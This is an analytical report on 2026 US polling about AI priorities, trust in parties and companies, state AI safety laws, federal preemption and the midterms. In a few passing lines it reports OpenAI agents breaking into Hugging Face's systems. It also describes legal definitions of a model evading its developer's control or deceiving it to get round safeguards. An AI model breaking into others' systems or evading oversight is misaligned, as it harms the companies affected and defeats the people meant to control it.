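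Cooperating with other countries is less popular than restricting them. Fifty-five percent of voters supported shared international safety standards and 26 percent opposed them, even after the institute told them that critics feared the standards would slow the United States down while China continued without restrictions. In Fox News' May poll, Balara reports, 51 percent wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49 percent preferred it to act independently. The Fox question left almost no room for indecision, and "independently" makes the alternative to coordination sound strong.

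### Innovation

Large majorities of voters put safety or the public interest ahead of innovation. The May poll by Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters which aim regulation should put first, and 80 percent chose protecting the public interest over promoting innovation. *Trump and AI*, a one-page set of results from an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, reports that 76 percent prioritized safety over innovation, including 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans.

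The size of the lead depends on how much the safety option commits people to. The last column leaves out people who chose neither answer, because some pollsters make it much easier than others to say "not sure".

| Survey | Safety option | Innovation option | Safety (%) | Innovation (%) | Safety, among those who chose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI* | Safety | Innovation | 76 | 12 | 86 |
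| Balara | Protecting the public interest | Promoting innovation | 80 | 19 | 81 |
| AI Policy Institute | More active safety review of advanced models | No new review requirements, and help for companies to develop AI quickly | 69 | 19 | 78 |
| Rutgers University | Strict regulation because of the risks | Minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59 | 25 | 70 |

Almost everyone likes the word "safety", but fewer people want strict regulation. The Rutgers question had no suitable answer for people who prefer moderate regulation, yet safety still led by more than two to one.

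These results help explain the AP-NORC finding that half of adults rated innovation highly. If only about 20 percent put innovation first when they have to choose, then at least 30 percent of adults value it highly but don't put it ahead of safety. The figures come from different samples, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

Young voters are more divided over innovation than older ones. In Fox News' May poll, 66 percent of voters under 30 put the public interest first, compared with 88 percent of those 65 and older. The AI Policy Institute also found young voters less keen on rules, with only half of those under 35 preferring required review of AI models to voluntary review. But in Fox News' December poll, voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and older to support a slower pace. The same two firms ran both Fox News polls and drew both samples from a voter file, but the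 competing aim was staying ahead of China in December and innovation in May. Young voters may care less about the race with China and more about what the technology can do, though each age group is small in a poll of 1,000 people.

None of these questions mentions curing diseases, the benefit that people seem to value most. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 83 percent said curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI that could match human experts, compared with 70 percent for faster economic growth and 60 percent for competing with other countries. "Innovation" is abstract, and many people probably associate it with the profits of technology companies. Asking people to accept a ten-year delay in a cancer treatment in exchange for safer AI would be a much harder test of their support for safety, and safety might not lead by 60 points.

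### Jobs or control

The two aims at the top of the AP-NORC poll could also conflict. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that voters lean toward economic disruption over AI falling out of human control when asked which worries them more. It gives no percentages, so the lean could be slight. It also reports that job displacement is voters' second biggest worry about AI, just behind the trustworthiness and reliability of the models.

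This is a choice between worries, and people's priorities for the government may be different. A voter could worry more about losing her job and still think Congress should deal first with AI that nobody can switch off, because she can look for another job herself.

Many policies would both make AI safer and protect jobs. Requiring a nurse to check an AI's reading of a scan keeps a person in charge and the nurse employed. A pause would delay both job losses and the arrival of systems that are hard to control. In the AI Policy Institute's question about data centers, the regulated option included worker retraining as well as safety rules, so we can't tell from the result which of them won people over.

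Successful safety measures can make AI a greater threat to jobs, because employers have more reason to replace staff with an AI that reliably does what they tell it to. Someone who mainly fears unemployment might therefore gain little from better control of AI, and could even be worse off.

### Pollsters with a position

Several of these polls come from groups that want a particular result. The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for AI safety, and the Foundation for American Innovation promotes technological progress. *Trump and AI* doesn't name a sponsor, but its sample size, use of web panels and description of the weighting closely match those of the AI Policy Institute's June poll, which suggests that the same pollster ran both. Fox News has a Democratic and a Republican firm run its polls together, which makes it harder for either side to slant a question.

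A sponsor can influence a poll's answers without asking anything false. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for a progressive advocacy group, asked whether people could use AI dangerously in the next few years, and its examples included biological and nuclear weapons and blackmail. Sixty-three percent said yes. The next question on the list was whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. It mentioned no drawbacks, and people who have just been thinking about nuclear weapons are more likely to want proof.

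The Future of Life Institute's survey gave people long descriptions of advanced AI before asking for their views. The descriptions balanced the great benefits supporters saw against the serious risks critics saw, but the one for superhuman AI added that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. People who read that know more than the average American about the argument for a pause, so their answers are a poor guide to what the public thinks now.

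Only some of the AI Policy Institute's central questions presented the counterargument to regulation, although the institute describes the central questions as doing so. One included a warning that too much regulation could create red tape and slow American innovation, and 68 percent still preferred a formal safety review to light-touch oversight. But the question that produced the institute's most lopsided result, with 78 percent preferring mandatory safety measures and 8 percent preferring no regulation, contains no counterargument. It describes the safety measures as preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control. It describes "no regulation" as leaving all responsibility for illegal activity with users, and mentions no benefits.

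The AI Policy Institute got almost the same result in places where elections are close. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reports leads of 81 percent to 6 in states with competitive Senate races and 81 to 8 in toss-up House districts. These results show that the preference is widespread, but not that voters would keep it if they had to give something up.

Still, the sponsors can't have created the preference for safety. The AI Policy Institute found that 69 percent chose safety over innovation, which is lower than the figures from Fox News and Quinnipiac, neither of which campaigns for AI rules. Sponsorship has more effect on the size of a majority and on whether a question mentions a trade-off.

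### AI against other issues

All of these questions are about AI alone, but in an election voters also weigh AI against prices, health care and other issues. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* conducted in late May and early June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than 9 in 10 of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, left AI out of their top two.

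People who named other issues may still care about extinction. They could name only two, and someone who can't pay the rent may put housing and wages first. Others may expect the danger to be decades away, or doubt that any politician can do much about it. The poll also came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and before the heads of the AI companies called for a slowdown in September, so the 6 percent may have grown by the time people voted.

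## Whom do Americans trust to handle AI?

Most adults in the September poll didn't trust either party more than the other to handle AI. Labow reports that 23 percent trusted the Democratic Party more, 21 percent trusted the Republican Party more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders report that nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally.

"Neither" was the most common answer, though well under half of adults chose it. About 6 in 10 chose one party or both, so they had some trust in at least one party, but it is hard to tell how much. Someone can trust the Democrats to do a better job than the Republicans and still expect them to do a poor job.

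Even among Democrats and Republicans, only about half thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly 3 in 10 in each party trusted neither. That leaves about 2 in 10 who trusted both equally or preferred the other party.

Independents must have been much more likely to trust neither party, because 39 percent of all adults chose "neither". If independents make up a fifth of adults, about three-quarters of them trusted neither party (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 75 = 39). The true share could be closer to 6 in 10, since "roughly 3 in 10" is rounded. In April, *Who Do Americans Trust* (Harty and Cousens, 2026) similarly found that, across a range of issues, about 6 in 10 independents either trusted neither party or weren't sure which they trusted more.

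### Is either party ahead?

The Democrats' 2-point lead is too small to count as a lead. The poll's margin of sampling error, 2.9 points, applies to a single percentage. A lead is the difference between two percentages from the same sample, and it has its own formula:

margin of a lead = 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and n is the effective sample size, about 1,140. After weighting, the 2,140 interviews give about as much precision as a simple random sample of that size.

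| Comparison | Lead (points) | Margin of the lead (points) | Likely range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats over Republicans | 2 | 3.9 | −2 to 6 |
| "Neither" over Democrats | 16 | 4.5 | 12 to 20 |

Among all adults, the Democrats could be anywhere from 6 points ahead of the Republicans to 2 points behind. AP-NORC would have needed about 8,000 interviews to show that a 2-point lead was real. But the lead of "neither" over the Democrats is more than three times its margin of error.

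### How the answer options change the result

NBC News (2026) offered similar choices to 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March. It asked whether the Democrats, the Republicans or "both about the same" would do a better job of dealing with AI, and told people to say so if they thought neither would do a good job. In July, Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) asked 3,554 adults which party they agreed with on AI policy, and let them choose "neither" but not "both".

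In April, Fox News (2026) gave 1,001 registered voters only the two parties to choose from. When someone said the parties were equal, the pollsters asked again, beginning "If you had to say one way or the other".

| Survey | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Both, or about the same (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labow, September 2026 | 23 | 21 | nearly 20 | 39 |
| Pew Research Center, July 2026 | 22 | 23 | not offered | 51 |
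| NBC News, February–March 2026 | 19 | 20 | 24 | 33 |
| Fox News, April 2026 | 51 | 46 | 1, after a second request | not offered |

The share choosing "neither" ranges from 33 to 51 percent in the first three surveys, but the share choosing a party varies much less. It was 44 percent in September, 45 percent in July and 39 percent in the NBC News poll. When people can choose an answer other than a party, only about 4 in 10 name a party, and how the rest divide depends on the other options. Without "both" as an option, some people who see no difference between the parties presumably choose "neither". Pew also asked about agreeing with policies, which people can't do if they haven't heard of them.

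In the Fox News poll, 97 percent named a party. If opinion stayed the same between early March and mid-April, about 60 percent of the voters who chose a party in that poll would have declined to choose one in the NBC News poll. For example, about half of Republicans preferred their own party in September, but 84 percent did in the Fox News poll, according to *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026).

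In the Fox News poll, a voter who expected both parties to do badly on AI still had to name the one that would do less badly, so the 51 percent who chose the Democrats don't all necessarily trust them on the issue. Only 42 percent of voters had a favorable opinion of the Democratic Party, and the same share had one of the Republican Party. At least 9 percent of voters (51 − 42) must therefore have chosen the Democrats on AI without viewing them favorably, and at least 4 percent (46 − 42) did the same with the Republicans.

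People who have to choose between the parties on AI seem to fall back on their usual one. The poll found a 51 to 46 split on AI, almost the same as the 52 to 47 split on which party's candidate people would vote for in their district. The gaps were wider on climate change, where Democrats led by 29 points, and on border security, where Republicans led by 16. The parties have had years to build reputations on those issues but don't have them on AI yet.

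The Fox News question shows no clear winner, even as a measure of which party people prefer. The 5-point lead is within the margin of error for a lead, which is about 6 points in a poll with a 3-point margin of error. Balara also concludes that neither party has a clear advantage.

### Is AI different from other issues?

In a spring 2026 CNN poll reported by ABC 17 News, significant shares of Americans trusted neither party on many issues. Harty and Cousens found that more than a quarter of Americans trusted neither party or weren't sure on a range of issues. The 39 percent for AI could simply reflect this general distrust.

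Two surveys that asked about AI and other issues in the same way suggest that Americans are less likely to favor either party on AI than on other issues. In the NBC News poll, 33 percent thought neither party would do a good job on AI, compared with 9 to 17 percent on seven other issues, including the economy, crime and healthcare. Another 24 percent thought the parties were about the same on AI, so 57 percent didn't favor either party on it. The next highest combined figure was 28 percent, on crime. In Pew's July survey, 51 percent agreed with neither party on AI, compared with 21 to 33 percent on 11 other issues.

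General distrust of the parties can therefore explain about half of the "neither" answers on AI in the NBC News poll, and up to two-thirds in Pew's. The rest must concern AI itself. Some people may have looked at what the parties propose and disliked it. Others may not know what either party proposes, and would answer differently if they did. Neither survey offered an option such as "I don't know enough", so we can't tell the two groups apart. The ratings of President Trump give a better idea of how many people lack a view.

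### Trump's rating on AI

In the September poll, 31 percent of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI and 67 percent disapproved. His overall approval in the AP-NORC topline was also 31 percent, with 69 percent disapproving. That was his lowest overall rating in a series that goes back to March 2017, though only slightly below the 32 percent he had twice in his first year. On the economy, 26 percent approved and 73 percent disapproved, and on immigration, 39 percent approved and 60 percent disapproved.

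The president's rating on AI matches his overall rating, so it is unclear whether people were judging his AI policy or had no view of it and gave their opinion of him instead. The 13-point gap between his ratings on immigration and the economy shows that some people do judge him issue by issue, but nearly everyone has an opinion on those two subjects.

Two other polls, both of likely voters, let people say they were unsure: Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), with 1,004 interviews, and *Trump and AI*, from mid-September.

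| Poll | Approve on AI (%) | Disapprove on AI (%) | Unsure or no answer on AI (%) | Approve overall (%) | Unsure or no answer overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 31 | 67 | about 2 | 31 | about 1 |
| Puck, July 2026 | 30 | 47 | 22 | 38 | 1 |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 19 | 52 | 29 | 37 | 2 |

Between 20 and 30 percent of likely voters had no firm view of Trump's handling of AI, though almost all of them had a view of Trump. In the Puck poll, no more than 3 percent were unsure about his handling of the economy, immigration or foreign policy. Nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an answer on AI, so many of them must have been people who would have said "not sure" if they could.

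Trump's own party had the most doubts about his handling of AI. In *Trump and AI*, 77 percent of Republicans approved of his job performance, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI and 42 percent weren't sure. If the unsure Republicans had to choose, and split the way their party does on his job performance, his approval on AI among Republicans would rise to about 72 percent (40 + 0.77 × 42). That is close to his job approval, which may explain why the two ratings matched in the AP-NORC poll.

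Some Democrats also seem to have been rating the president more than his AI policy. In *Trump and AI*, 86 percent of Democrats disapproved of his handling of AI, but 34 percent weren't sure whether he put innovation or safety first. So at least 20 percent of Democrats (86 + 34 − 100) disapproved without being sure which he put first.

Many other voters had an AI-related reason to disapprove. In the same poll, 76 percent put safety first and 55 percent thought Trump put innovation first, so at least 31 percent of voters disagreed with what they thought was his priority. Stephanie Stewart, the science teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that the administration was letting companies "do whatever they want".

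About half of the likely voters in these two polls disapproved even when they could easily have said they were unsure, so that part of the 67 percent is fairly firm. The other 15 to 20 points are less firm, though part of the difference may come from the samples. Trump was more popular among these likely voters than among AP-NORC's sample of all adults.

His approval is harder to estimate. It was 11 points lower in *Trump and AI* than in the Puck poll, more than sampling error can explain. Trump had spoken against a slowdown two days before the later poll began, which may have reduced his support. But the Puck poll also let people answer "somewhat approve", and more than half of those who approved chose that answer. Some of them might have chosen "not sure" if the only alternative had been a plain "approve".

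### Companies, Congress and the states

Americans trust the companies that build AI no more than they trust the politicians. In the Quinnipiac University Poll from late September, 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, with 45 percent answering none at all and 29 percent "not so much". Another 21 percent had some trust, and only 3 percent had a lot. The chief executives who had called for slower development earlier that month evidently hadn't won over most of the public, but without an earlier poll we can't tell whether the call raised or lowered trust in them.

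Americans trust the businesses that use AI about as little as the ones that make it. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27 percent trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. Trust fell further among adults under 30, from 30 to 20 percent, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent. Republicans remained the most trusting political group, though their share fell from 41 to 35 percent.

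Surprisingly, the tech industry came first when Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI. Balara reports 28 percent for the industry, 26 percent for state governments, 24 percent for Congress and 11 percent for the president. About 1 in 10 didn't think anyone should regulate it.

The industry came first largely because the question had three government answers and only one for companies. The states, Congress and the president together got 61 percent, more than twice the industry's share. Congress and the president alone got 35 percent. The industry's 2-point lead over the states is well within the margin of error for that lead, about 4.5 points.

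Only 11 percent of voters wanted the president to oversee AI, which is low even for a question with several options. In the same December poll, 44 percent approved of Trump's job performance. Even if all of the 11 percent approved of him, three-quarters of the voters who approved chose someone else or no one. Many of his supporters may think that Congress or the states should make the rules, whoever is president.

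In May, Fox News asked voters about each body separately. Balara reports that 54 percent thought the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, 51 percent said the same of the federal government, and 39 percent said so of state governments. These shares add up to 144 percent, so at least 22 percent of voters gave a great deal of responsibility to more than one body. Voters who chose only one body in December may have been willing to involve others.

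Giving someone responsibility is also different from trusting them. People can think a chemical company should be responsible for cleaning up a river it polluted and still want an inspector to check the work. That would explain why more than half of voters give the tech industry a great deal of responsibility when only about a quarter of adults trust its leaders.

Americans trust their country more than they trust any of these groups. The Washington Times (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 44 percent had a lot or some trust in the United States to regulate AI well, and 47 percent had little or none. Republicans were more trusting than Democrats, by 54 percent to 36. The phrase "the United States" covers courts, agencies and states as well as politicians, and may prompt some patriotic answers. But only 25 percent of adults in Pew's July survey had a favorable view of Congress, which would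 have to pass any national law.

### Why people want rules from politicians they distrust

About 8 in 10 adults want the government to keep AI under human control, but many of them don't trust the politicians who would have to do it. Since 39 percent of adults trust neither party on AI, between 19 percent (80 + 39 − 100) and 39 percent of adults both want human control and trust neither party. At least half of those who want human control therefore have some trust in one or both parties. The overlap is larger for the president. Because 67 percent of adults disapprove of how he is handling AI, at least 47 percent (80 + 67 − 100) both want human control and disapprove of his handling.

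Much of this is less contradictory than it sounds. The question about priorities asked what the government should do, and people who think it is failing at something may want it to try harder. Distrust of companies is another reason to want rules. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards and 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, so at least 60 percent of adults held both views. Someone who distrusts both politicians and executives might still favor "independent" standards because the word suggests that neither group would write them, though the question didn't specify who would.

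Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster whose firm helped conduct the NBC News poll, says in NBC News' *Majority of voters say risks of AI outweigh the benefits* that AI is "up for grabs" for both parties. Many people are unsure about Trump's handling of AI, and half of each party's supporters don't yet prefer their own party on the issue, which supports his view.

But persuading people on AI may not be easy, or win many votes. Harty and Cousens found that people who lost trust in the Republican Party on issues such as immigration didn't necessarily move to the Democrats. In the Puck poll, only 4 percent of likely voters named AI as one of the country's two biggest issues, compared with 45 percent for the cost of living.

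Stewart's answer to Ortutay and Sanders fits both McInturff's view and a more pessimistic one. She calls herself moderate, sees good on both sides and thinks people in Washington act only for themselves. She doubts that the Democrats would do a better job on AI, but she left room to change her mind with the words "until I see anything coming from anyone". If many of the 39 percent are also open to changing their minds, a party could earn their trust by passing a law that works, but even a good law might not help if they have given up on politicians altogether.

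## Has government policy followed these priorities?

Federal policy on AI has roughly reversed the public's order of priorities. By early December 2026 the government had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips and tried to remove rules on AI companies. Congress had passed no law requiring companies to keep powerful models under control, and no major law protecting workers from AI. California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on human control of AI, though these mostly require companies to explain what they do and report what goes wrong.

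### Federal policy on human control

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety test results to the government. Three days later, Trump signed a replacement that made it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did call for research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work, partly because the military can't rely on unpredictable systems. It also called for government testing of powerful models for national security risks. But the Commerce Department's testing center has relied on companies to submit their models voluntarily. In the June poll by the AI Policy Institute, 65 percent of likely voters preferred required review of the most capable models, and 22 percent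 preferred voluntary review.

Members of Congress wrote AI bills but didn't pass them. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft bill that one safety group criticized for doing too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, days after the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bipartisan bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were still pending in December (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026).

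### What the state laws require

The three state laws apply to large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. In California and New York, large developers are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers, a payments news site, compared the laws in November 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois audits in July.

| Law | In force from | Main requirements |
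|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar rules, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

A safety framework explains how a company will assess and limit catastrophic risks. The California law defines those risks to include a model evading the control of its developer or user, so a company has to explain publicly how it deals with that possibility. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework. However, the law doesn't set a minimum level of control, so a company can comply by making modest promises and keeping them.

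The reporting rule has limits too. In California, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone, as OpenAI's did in July, the incident counts only if it meets another part of the definition, such as the agent deceiving its developer to get around safeguards in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Reports also come after control has failed, so they can only help officials and other companies prevent later failures.

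Illinois comes closest to the independent safety standards that most adults supported in the September Quinnipiac poll, because it requires companies to undergo outside audits. But the audits don't begin until 2028, which is a long wait when the best models change every few months.

California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, nearly required the "off switch" that most voters wanted in the AI Policy Institute's poll. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a powerful model completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53, which he signed the following year, has no such requirement.

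States have also acted on the other meaning of human control, that people should make the final decisions. Since January 2025, a California law has barred health insurers from using AI alone to deny care as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must decide. The rule addresses a common objection in Pew's healthcare survey.

### Little protection for workers

About as many people rated protecting workers highly as rated human control highly, but governments have done less to protect workers. The AI Action Plan promised to fund retraining and to study AI's effect on jobs. These are "buffers" in the Brookings classification because they help people after their work has changed. In November 2025 Hawley and Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department every quarter, but it would only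 count the losses.

The state laws that have passed mostly cover how employers use AI to judge people. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and firing, and they may not use it in ways that discriminate. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire someone, but Newsom vetoed it as too broad. Neither measure would help Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, keep his job if his company openly replaced him with a self-driving truck.

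Part of the problem is that politicians don't agree on what would work, or don't know. A week after the midterms, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said at a discussion, "I don't think we have a robust policy response set of answers yet" (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). He suggested job training and rules on AI-related layoffs, but acknowledged that it is hard to tell when automation caused a layoff. New York has had this difficulty since 2025, when it began asking employers on its layoff notices whether automation played a part. An employer that cuts staff after buying an AI system can usually cite weak sales or a reorganization instead.

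Nick Penniman, whose group Issue One works on political reform, told the same audience that the government was doing too little to prepare. He doubted that universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be large enough to support people who lost their jobs.

### The case for not slowing down

The administration presents AI as a race. According to the Action Plan, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and benefit economically and militarily. In the administration's view, rules that slow American companies would help a rival, and they would be harder on start-ups, which can't afford as many lawyers as Google. Vice President JD Vance told foreign leaders in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

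That argument serves three of the public's six aims: growth, innovation and competition with China. It depends on two claims that people can reasonably dispute. The first is that safety rules would slow companies enough to matter. Publishing a framework probably wouldn't, but waiting for a government license might. The second is that the leading country would keep control of what it built. A country gains little by winning the race with a system it can't stop, and this risk worries many of the people who want human control.

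The administration's chip policy has been less consistent than its talk of a race suggests. In December 2025 Trump said that the chipmaker Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. His administration later tightened the rules, requiring licenses from 19 November 2026 for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster.

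The November rule closes a gap in the older controls, which restricted where chips went more than who used them. Under those controls, a Chinese company could rent time on Nvidia chips in another country without importing any. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese lab Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost that access entirely.

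Respondents to the AP-NORC poll rated competition with China lowest of the six aims, but the chip rule may well be popular. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll supported limits of this kind, and people can support keeping chips from a rival without wanting their own country to build AI faster.

On the environment, federal policy has moved away from what most adults say they want. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers. Towns, counties and candidates for governor have resisted data centers. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia in November had all taken a hard line against them.

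### Should Washington be able to stop the states?

States have passed most of the rules on AI, so preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules, could block much of the country's AI regulation. Trump's allies tried twice in 2025 to get preemption through Congress. The House approved a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill in May, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July. In the autumn, Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill but gave up for lack of support.

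Trump then acted without Congress, signing an order in December 2025 that called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too onerous. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has since opposed each of these moves. It argues that no president or agency can erase a state's AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The Constitution puts federal law above state law, but an executive order is not a law passed by Congress, and an agency needs authority from Congress before its rules can override a state's. The administration can still sue, and the threat of losing money may discourage some states from regulating AI whatever the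 courts decide.

Supporters of preemption say that fifty sets of rules would be costly to follow, especially for small companies, and that California shouldn't make policy for the whole country. The cost argument is weaker for the laws on frontier developers, which exempt small companies and resemble one another. Opponents say that removing state laws before Congress has passed its own would leave no rules. They can also point out that states have acted while Congress hasn't, and that Congress can learn from what they try.

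The Trahan and Obernolte draft was an attempted compromise that offered new federal rules in exchange for three years of preemption. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the preemption would have covered state laws on the development of AI. That presumably means laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but not rules about how an employer or insurer uses AI. A leading House Democrat soon opposed the draft, and Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes the party as divided between working with Republicans and proposing sweeping rules of its own.

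### How preemption polls

Preemption was the weakest proposal the AI Policy Institute tested in June. The institute gave likely voters three options for state authority over AI.

| Preferred arrangement | All (%) | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Independents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States can regulate until Congress passes a law | 50 | 54 | 47 | 48 |
| States can set their own rules indefinitely | 20 | 19 | 20 | 22 |
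| States can't regulate AI | 16 | 16 | 20 | 11 |
| Not sure | 14 | 11 | 13 | 19 |

The institute campaigns for AI safety rules and used an opt-in sample, but its question is fairly neutral. "Weakest" overstates the contrast, because that proposal was offered with two alternatives, while most of the others had one or none. Any option gets less support when people have more alternatives to choose from.

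The institute adds the top two rows together and concludes that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. The same results show that 66 percent (50 + 16) chose an arrangement in which the states would give way once Congress acted, or sooner. Only a fifth wanted the states to keep their power whatever Congress did. The poll is strong evidence against preempting state laws without replacing them, as in the ten-year ban. It is not evidence against a deal like the one in the June draft, and many of the 50 percent might accept one if they thought the federal rules were good.

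Other polls by groups with a position also found more opposition to preemption than support. Public Citizen, which campaigns against preemption, collects them in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). In a November 2025 YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, 57 percent opposed putting preemption in the defense bill and 19 percent supported it. Trump voters opposed it by 43 percent to 25. Some of them may have objected to using a military spending bill for this purpose rather than to preemption itself.

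In a poll for Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, nearly three in five likely voters opposed a moratorium on state AI laws, and voters trusted the states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one. But in the Fox News poll from May, which had no campaigning sponsor, more voters wanted the federal government to have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI than wanted the states to. People seem to want national rules, with states free to act in the meantime, which is the option half of the AI Policy Institute's respondents chose.

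### Did AI decide votes in the midterms?

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Voter survey results on AI's role range from 1 percent to more than half because the surveys asked very different questions. Several of the figures here come from *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), an analysis of the surveys and local votes.

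| Survey | What voters said | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress | 56 |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were a "crucial" factor | about 25 |
| TrueDot, October | Data centers were the most important issue in their vote | 3 |
| NBC News, October | AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country | 3 |
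| Cygnal, after the election | AI was what drove their vote | 1 |

The NBC News exit poll had people rate each issue separately, so it has the same weakness as AP-NORC's question about aims. Ninety percent called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran, 73 percent immigration enforcement and 56 percent AI and data centers. Those shares add up to 382 percent, so the average voter called nearly four of the five issues crucial or major. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) similarly found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial one.

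TrueDot, a polling company, measured how much question wording matters by randomly splitting 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked "how much" only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33 percent said data centers had influenced their vote. The 24-point difference is far too large to be due to chance. Many people will say an issue influenced their vote if the question assumes that it did.

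OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and has an interest in data centers looking like a minor issue, but its funding can't explain why other polls agree. NBC News also got 3 percent in October, and Cygnal, a Republican firm, got even less. An AP-NORC survey reported before the election also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

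None of these questions was about human control or protecting workers. Most were about data centers, which people worry about largely because of their own electricity bills. The NBC News exit poll would count someone who voted to keep her power bill down as an AI voter, even if she had never thought about whether AI could escape control.

### The evidence from the results

The side opposing data centers won nearly all the local votes on them. Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections, counted 41 local measures, and Mills reports that opponents of development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures against data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped build them. Lundry counted 47 measures and found that the side favoring restrictions won 46, with a median vote of 77 percent. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters overturned four rezonings with votes of about 80 percent, even though the developer's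 deal had reportedly collapsed months before.

Restrictions got less support when a measure was more abstract. Lundry found that the side favoring restrictions averaged 76 percent when the ballot wording mentioned data centers and 64 percent when it didn't. Support averaged 51 percent for measures that only set up a procedure, such as a public vote on large developments. About 260,000 people voted on the 47 measures, a tiny share of the national electorate, and many lived where opponents of data centers had already organized.

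The effect is harder to find in races between candidates. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans (87 percent) known to have lost by the next day were "boosters", the magazine's term for strong supporters of AI's growth. It concludes that boosters were the most likely to lose, but that depends on what share of all House Republicans were boosters. If that share was also about 87 percent, boosters were no more likely to lose than other House Republicans.

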